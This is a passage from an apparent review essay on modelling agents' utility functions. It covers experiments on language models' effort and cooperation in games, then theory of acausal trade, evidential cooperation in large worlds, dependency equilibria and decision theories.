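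Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences affect their behaviour. Utilities fitted for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome each would fund.

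If the models were maximising the fitted utility functions and believed the offer, they should have worked harder for the outcomes they preferred. The table shows how often the panel chose the first of two entries, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | First entry judged better |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
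| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The second row shows that the models could write better and that the panel noticed the improvement. The last row shows that the models didn't ignore the consequences of winning. They may have doubted the sponsor's offer, or they may habitually do ordinary tasks equally well whatever the reward. In either case, a utility function that predicted nearly all of a model's answers to one kind of question didn't help predict how well the model would write.

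### Language models in games

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in games. In one 2023 study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. Quantal response can explain the human rate, with λ at about 0.53 for the payoffs used earlier, but not GPT-3.5's, because an error-prone player who cares only about its own payoff never cooperates more than half the time.

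A different utility function could explain it. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so a player who values the other's payoff more than half as much as its own will usually cooperate. A modeller who assumes that the payoffs in a game's table are the player's utilities can get even the most likely action wrong. People's utilities can also differ from the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often reject offers below about 30 per cent, even though accepting would leave them with more.

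Teo proposes that language models reproduce the textbook solutions of famous games because they have read them, while people deviate because their reasoning is limited. This fits the results from *beauty contests*, where players try to name the number closest to some fraction of the average guess. Language models chose closer to the Nash equilibrium than people did. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, GPT-3.5 was further from that solution than people were. Language models also did worse than people in a game with no single textbook answer, where players had to coordinate on one of two equilibria.

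*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four newer language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs with patterns a player could exploit. The data included 129,087 choices by 411 people and 90,000 by each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on.

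Every other model that Wang and colleagues tried predicted both people and language models better than Nash equilibrium, which gives every move a probability of one third. The error comes more from assuming equilibrium than from using utility functions. A player who wants to win should exploit a predictable opponent, and a utility model that includes the player's beliefs about the opponent would predict that.

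The best predictions came from programs that another AI system, AlphaEvolve, wrote and improved to fit the recorded choices. For the language models, these programs also beat or matched a neural network trained on the same data. Like ROTE's scripts, they are guesses about how the players choose. They partly resemble utility models, since they learn how much each move is worth and predict what the opponent will do. The program for people only counted the opponent's past moves. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted what the opponent did after each of its own moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed record.

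The program fitted to people predicted the language models less well than the programs fitted to them, even after Wang and colleagues adjusted its parameters to the new data. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. A modeller who has studied one of these systems may therefore be able to predict another, but shouldn't assume that it plays like a person. A model of an AI system can also go out of date quickly. In an earlier study of a similar game with ten rounds, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

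## Can agents that never interact cooperate by predicting utility functions?

In the tests on people and language models, the modeller had recorded choices to learn from or at least knew the game. Some philosophers and AI researchers study agents that have neither advantage because they can never interact. These agents might live in parts of the universe too far apart for any signal to travel between them.

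In *acausal trade*, two agents that never interact each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. The trade is "acausal" because neither agent's action affects the other's. The agents can't read each other's code or watch each other's behaviour, so they have to rely on a prior over which agents exist, what they want and how they choose.

### Giving up one unit for three

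Suppose Ann can give up 1 unit of utility to give Bob 3, and Bob can do the same for her. If the probability that Bob exists and reciprocates is 0.5, Ann expects to receive 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units, which is more than the 1 unit she gives up.

But Bob has never met Ann and has to guess what she values. If his guess is right with probability 0.6, and a wrong guess produces nothing she wants, her expected return falls to 0.9, which is less than what she gives up. She would gain from the trade only if the probability were above two thirds. Bob faces the same odds and payoffs, so if he reasons well he won't give either.

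The word "reciprocates" hides a further assumption. If Bob gives with probability 0.5 whatever Ann does, she can expect the same benefit from him either way, and giving just costs her 1. What matters is how much more likely Bob is to give if Ann gives than if she doesn't. Call this difference *d*, and let *g* be the probability that Bob guesses Ann's values correctly. Ann's expected gain from giving is then

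3 × *g* × *d* − 1.

A good prior over utility functions raises *g*. It doesn't determine *d*, which depends on how Bob makes decisions.

### Agents in separate rooms

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) imagines agents in separate rooms. Each agent exists with some probability and can act only in its own room, but it can use its resources there to serve another agent's utility function. The agents never meet and can't be sure that anyone else exists.

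In the simplest case there are two agents, and helping gets harder the more an agent has already done. Raising the other's utility by *x* costs *x*²/2 in total. If each agent exists with probability *q*, independently of the other, and both follow the same rule, an agent that exists expects to gain *qx* − *x*²/2. This is highest when *x* equals *q*:

| Chance that the other agent exists | Help each agent gives | Cost of giving it | Expected help received | Expected gain |
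| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability that each agent assigns to the other's existence cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a *double decrease*. The partner is less likely to exist, and if it does exist, it gives less because it is equally unsure that the first agent exists.

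Having many possible partners can make up for the low chance that any one of them exists. If the losses from helping different partners simply add up, a hundred possible partners, each with a one in ten chance of existing, are worth as much as one partner who is certain to exist.

When some agents are more likely to exist than others, they also have to decide how much each one's utility should count. *Acausal trade* compares weighting all utilities equally with weighting them by each agent's probability of existing. It also compares imagining a negotiation before anyone knows who will exist with negotiating as agents who already know that they themselves exist.

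Here is what these deals would mean if A exists with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4, using the same costs as before. The gains are what each agent expects once it knows that it exists:

| Deal | Help A gives | A's expected gain | Help B gives | B's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before existence, equal weights | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Before existence, weighted by probability | 0.5 | 0.675 | 2 | −1.6 |
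| After existence, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0 |
| After existence, weighted by probability | 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 | −1.12 |

Deals that agents make before they exist avoid the double decrease, because the help each agent gives depends at most on the ratio of the two probabilities. If such a deal gives the agents equal weight, then, oddly, an agent with a one in a billion chance of existing counts as much as one that is certain to exist, but it doesn't count at all if its chance is zero. Weighting by probability avoids this sudden change, but B loses heavily if it turns out to exist.

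Armstrong argues that an agent in B's position has no reason to honour such a deal. An agent can often profit by committing before it learns how a gamble turned out, but no agent can commit before it exists. He compares the deal to insurance against non-existence, which nobody needs because anyone able to buy it already exists. He allows exceptions, for instance if many other agents would enforce the deal, or if the agent cares about worlds in which it never existed.

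In Harsanyi's lottery game, each player updates on its own type before choosing, whereas a deal made before existence requires the agents to share a prior and then not update it. Armstrong also asks how the agents could come to share that prior, and how much effort they would need to rule out logically impossible agents. The worry about a shared prior is more serious here than for ordinary players, who might have read the same statistics or grown up in the same culture.

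### A large universe

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced *superrationality*, the idea that people who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion and should choose with that in mind. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) adapts one of his examples, in which twenty people each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but each person gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

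If each of the others is *d* more likely to cooperate when you cooperate, cooperating gains you 19 × 2 × *d* − 5 dollars. This is positive when *d* is above about 0.13, so with this many participants, a fairly weak link between their choices is enough.

Oesterheld combines this with the hypothesis that the universe is vast and contains many agents who think about such problems the way we do. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with hardly any left. She could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a flourishing society of artists and scientists worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a fascinating world full of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little that she values. If the two think alike, each has reason to expect that the other will help if she does.

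The two agents need to make decisions in similar ways but have different values, since agents who want the same things have little to trade. They also have to care about what happens in places they can never visit. Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. He suggests estimating those functions by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values, though he expects this to provide only weak evidence.

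His argument is much weaker on Earth, because people usually have other evidence about what those around them will do. Suppose Ann has watched Bob for years and is 99 per cent sure that he will defect. Her own choice would barely change that estimate. Observing an agent makes its utility function easier to learn, but tends to weaken this reason for cooperating with it.

### Uncertain partners and dependency equilibria

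*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalizes the proposal as a Bayesian game. Each distant agent is a player whose type describes its values and circumstances, and the players share a prior over types. A player's utility is the sum of all players' contributions to it.

In such a game, a player's choice doesn't change what the others contribute, so in a Bayesian equilibrium each type serves only its own values. Treutlein therefore uses *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions in which each action with positive probability gives the player who takes it the highest expected utility, *conditional on taking it*.

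In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, suppose that with probability 0.99 both players cooperate, and with probability 0.01 both defect. A player's expected payoff is then 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. Cooperating remains better as the 0.01 shrinks towards zero. In the limit both players certainly cooperate, and this is a dependency equilibrium. The definition uses a limit because conditional expectations are undefined for an action with zero probability.

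Treutlein gives an example with two equally likely types. A player can compromise, which is worth 2 to every player of either type, or act selfishly, which is worth 3 to players of its own type and nothing to the rest. Suppose everyone makes the same choice:

| Number of other players | Expected utility if all compromise | Expected utility if all are selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
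| 10 | 22 | 18 |

Compromise can be a dependency equilibrium when a player faces three or more others. With one other player, it isn't worthwhile even if their choices are perfectly linked, because a player's own contribution to itself matters too much.

How much the players gain also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In another of Treutlein's models, two types can each spend resources on either type's values. The table shows the gain from the Nash bargaining solution, compared with each type spending everything on itself. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources:

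| Belief that another player is of the other type | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is the logarithm of resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The square-root column shows Armstrong's double decrease. The decline is slower with logarithmic utility because a small share of the resources is worth nearly as much as a large one.

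Treutlein also proved that any definite plan of action is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as in some Bayesian equilibrium. This leaves many possible deals. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a focal point, but distant agents can't check that they all use the same rule, and a group of them may do better by making a separate deal without the others.

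The proof assumes that if any player departs from the plan, the others can be expected to play the Bayesian equilibrium instead. It doesn't derive this link between choices from anything about the players. If their choices are independent, only Bayesian equilibria remain. Treutlein acknowledges that assuming all players share the same beliefs about each other's actions is too restrictive when they have no repeated interaction or mutual simulation to produce those beliefs. Dropping the shared prior over types might reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis".

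### Does Bob's choice depend on Ann's?

A causal decision theorist would set *d* to zero in all these examples, because nothing Ann does can affect Bob. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply this reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. A causal decision theorist defects because they treat the chance that the copy cooperates as fixed, even though the copy is certain to make the same choice.

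Evidential decision theorists reply that Ann should use the probabilities she would have after learning her own choice. Causal theorists can answer that it isn't always worth giving something up to get good news. If a gene causes both a harmless habit and a disease, giving up the habit doesn't remove the gene. Similarly, Ann's generosity might be a sign that agents like her are generous without making Bob any more generous. Evidential theorists can reply that the cases differ because Ann's evidence about Bob comes from her reasoning about what to choose, and she can't observe its conclusion before she finishes it.

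*Updateless* decision theories link the agents' choices differently. The agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and treats that choice as determining the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning is run. If Bob runs exactly the same reasoning as Ann, it is logically impossible for them to reach different answers. But Ann then has to consider what would follow if her program gave an answer that it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein call such impossible suppositions *counterpossibles* and describe two attempts to formalise reasoning about them. There is no agreed method for the harder case of programs that are similar but not identical.

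Critics of causal decision theory often point out that its followers would want to change how they make decisions. Armstrong notes that a causal agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box, but only for predictions made after the rewriting. Such an agent would see no benefit in rewriting itself to trade acausally, because Bob can't detect any change that Ann makes to herself.

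Even if we accept that choices can be linked without causation, Ann still needs a number for *d*. Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents may resemble each other because they share an origin or found the same solution to a similar problem. They also prove that, under a prior favouring simple universes, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, but this may be very little. Ann needs a *d* of at least 0.56 if Bob guesses her values correctly 60 per cent of the time.

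Treutlein describes another difficulty. To estimate how Bob's choice depends on hers, Ann has to work out how he would reason, while he is trying to work out the same about her. What she can infer may depend on how she commits to respond to him, so she can't settle her beliefs about Bob before choosing. The regress of expectations therefore returns in a form that a prior over utility functions doesn't end.

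### Language models that know how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on such a link when told about it. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and were told how similar the other player was to them, as a score from 0 to 100 per cent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

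Six models never cooperated at a score of 0 per cent, but cooperated more as the score rose and reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its written reasoning it often treated the other player's choice as something it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

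In their written reasoning, the models rarely appealed to the total welfare of both players. They mostly described cooperation as the best way to get a high payoff for themselves, and they appealed to superrationality more often as the score rose.

Kundu and colleagues used this reasoning to define a *similarity equilibrium*, in which no player gains by switching strategy if it expects the other to make the same switch with probability *b*. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who leaves joint cooperation expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for continuing to cooperate, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least one half. A similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 the players choose the strategy that is best if everyone follows it.

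The experiment shows that some models will use a value of *d* they are given, but not that they can estimate one. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. A distant agent that cooperated this readily would often give up utility and get nothing in return.

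### Arguments in place of simulations

In many stories about acausal trade, two distant civilisations simulate each other. Each simulation then contains a simulation of the civilisation running it, so the simulation regress returns. Andrew Critch, who proved that FairBots can cooperate after a limited search, argues that the civilisations could write arguments about each other instead. An argument can refer to the other side's argument without containing a running copy of it.

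He illustrates this with Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let *S* be the statement "if it is provable that both sides cooperate, then both cooperate". Suppose each side follows the rule of cooperating if it finds a proof of *S*:

1. If both sides cooperate, *S* is true whatever anyone can prove. So a proof that both cooperate would also give a proof of *S*.
2. By their rule, both sides cooperate if *S* is provable.
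3. So if it is provable that both cooperate, both cooperate. That is *S*, which we have now proved.
4. Both sides can find this proof, so both cooperate.

This avoids the nesting, but the second step relies on both sides following the rule. Two programs could check this by reading each other's code. Ann can't read Bob's code, and knowing his utility function wouldn't tell her which rule he follows.

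Critch thinks a civilisation should look for norms that a great many others would accept, instead of making separate trades with each. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as getting others' consent before entering their territory. A norm like this could suit agents with very different utility functions, so Ann would need to know less about what Bob wants. She would still need some reason to think he follows it. Critch also doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms.
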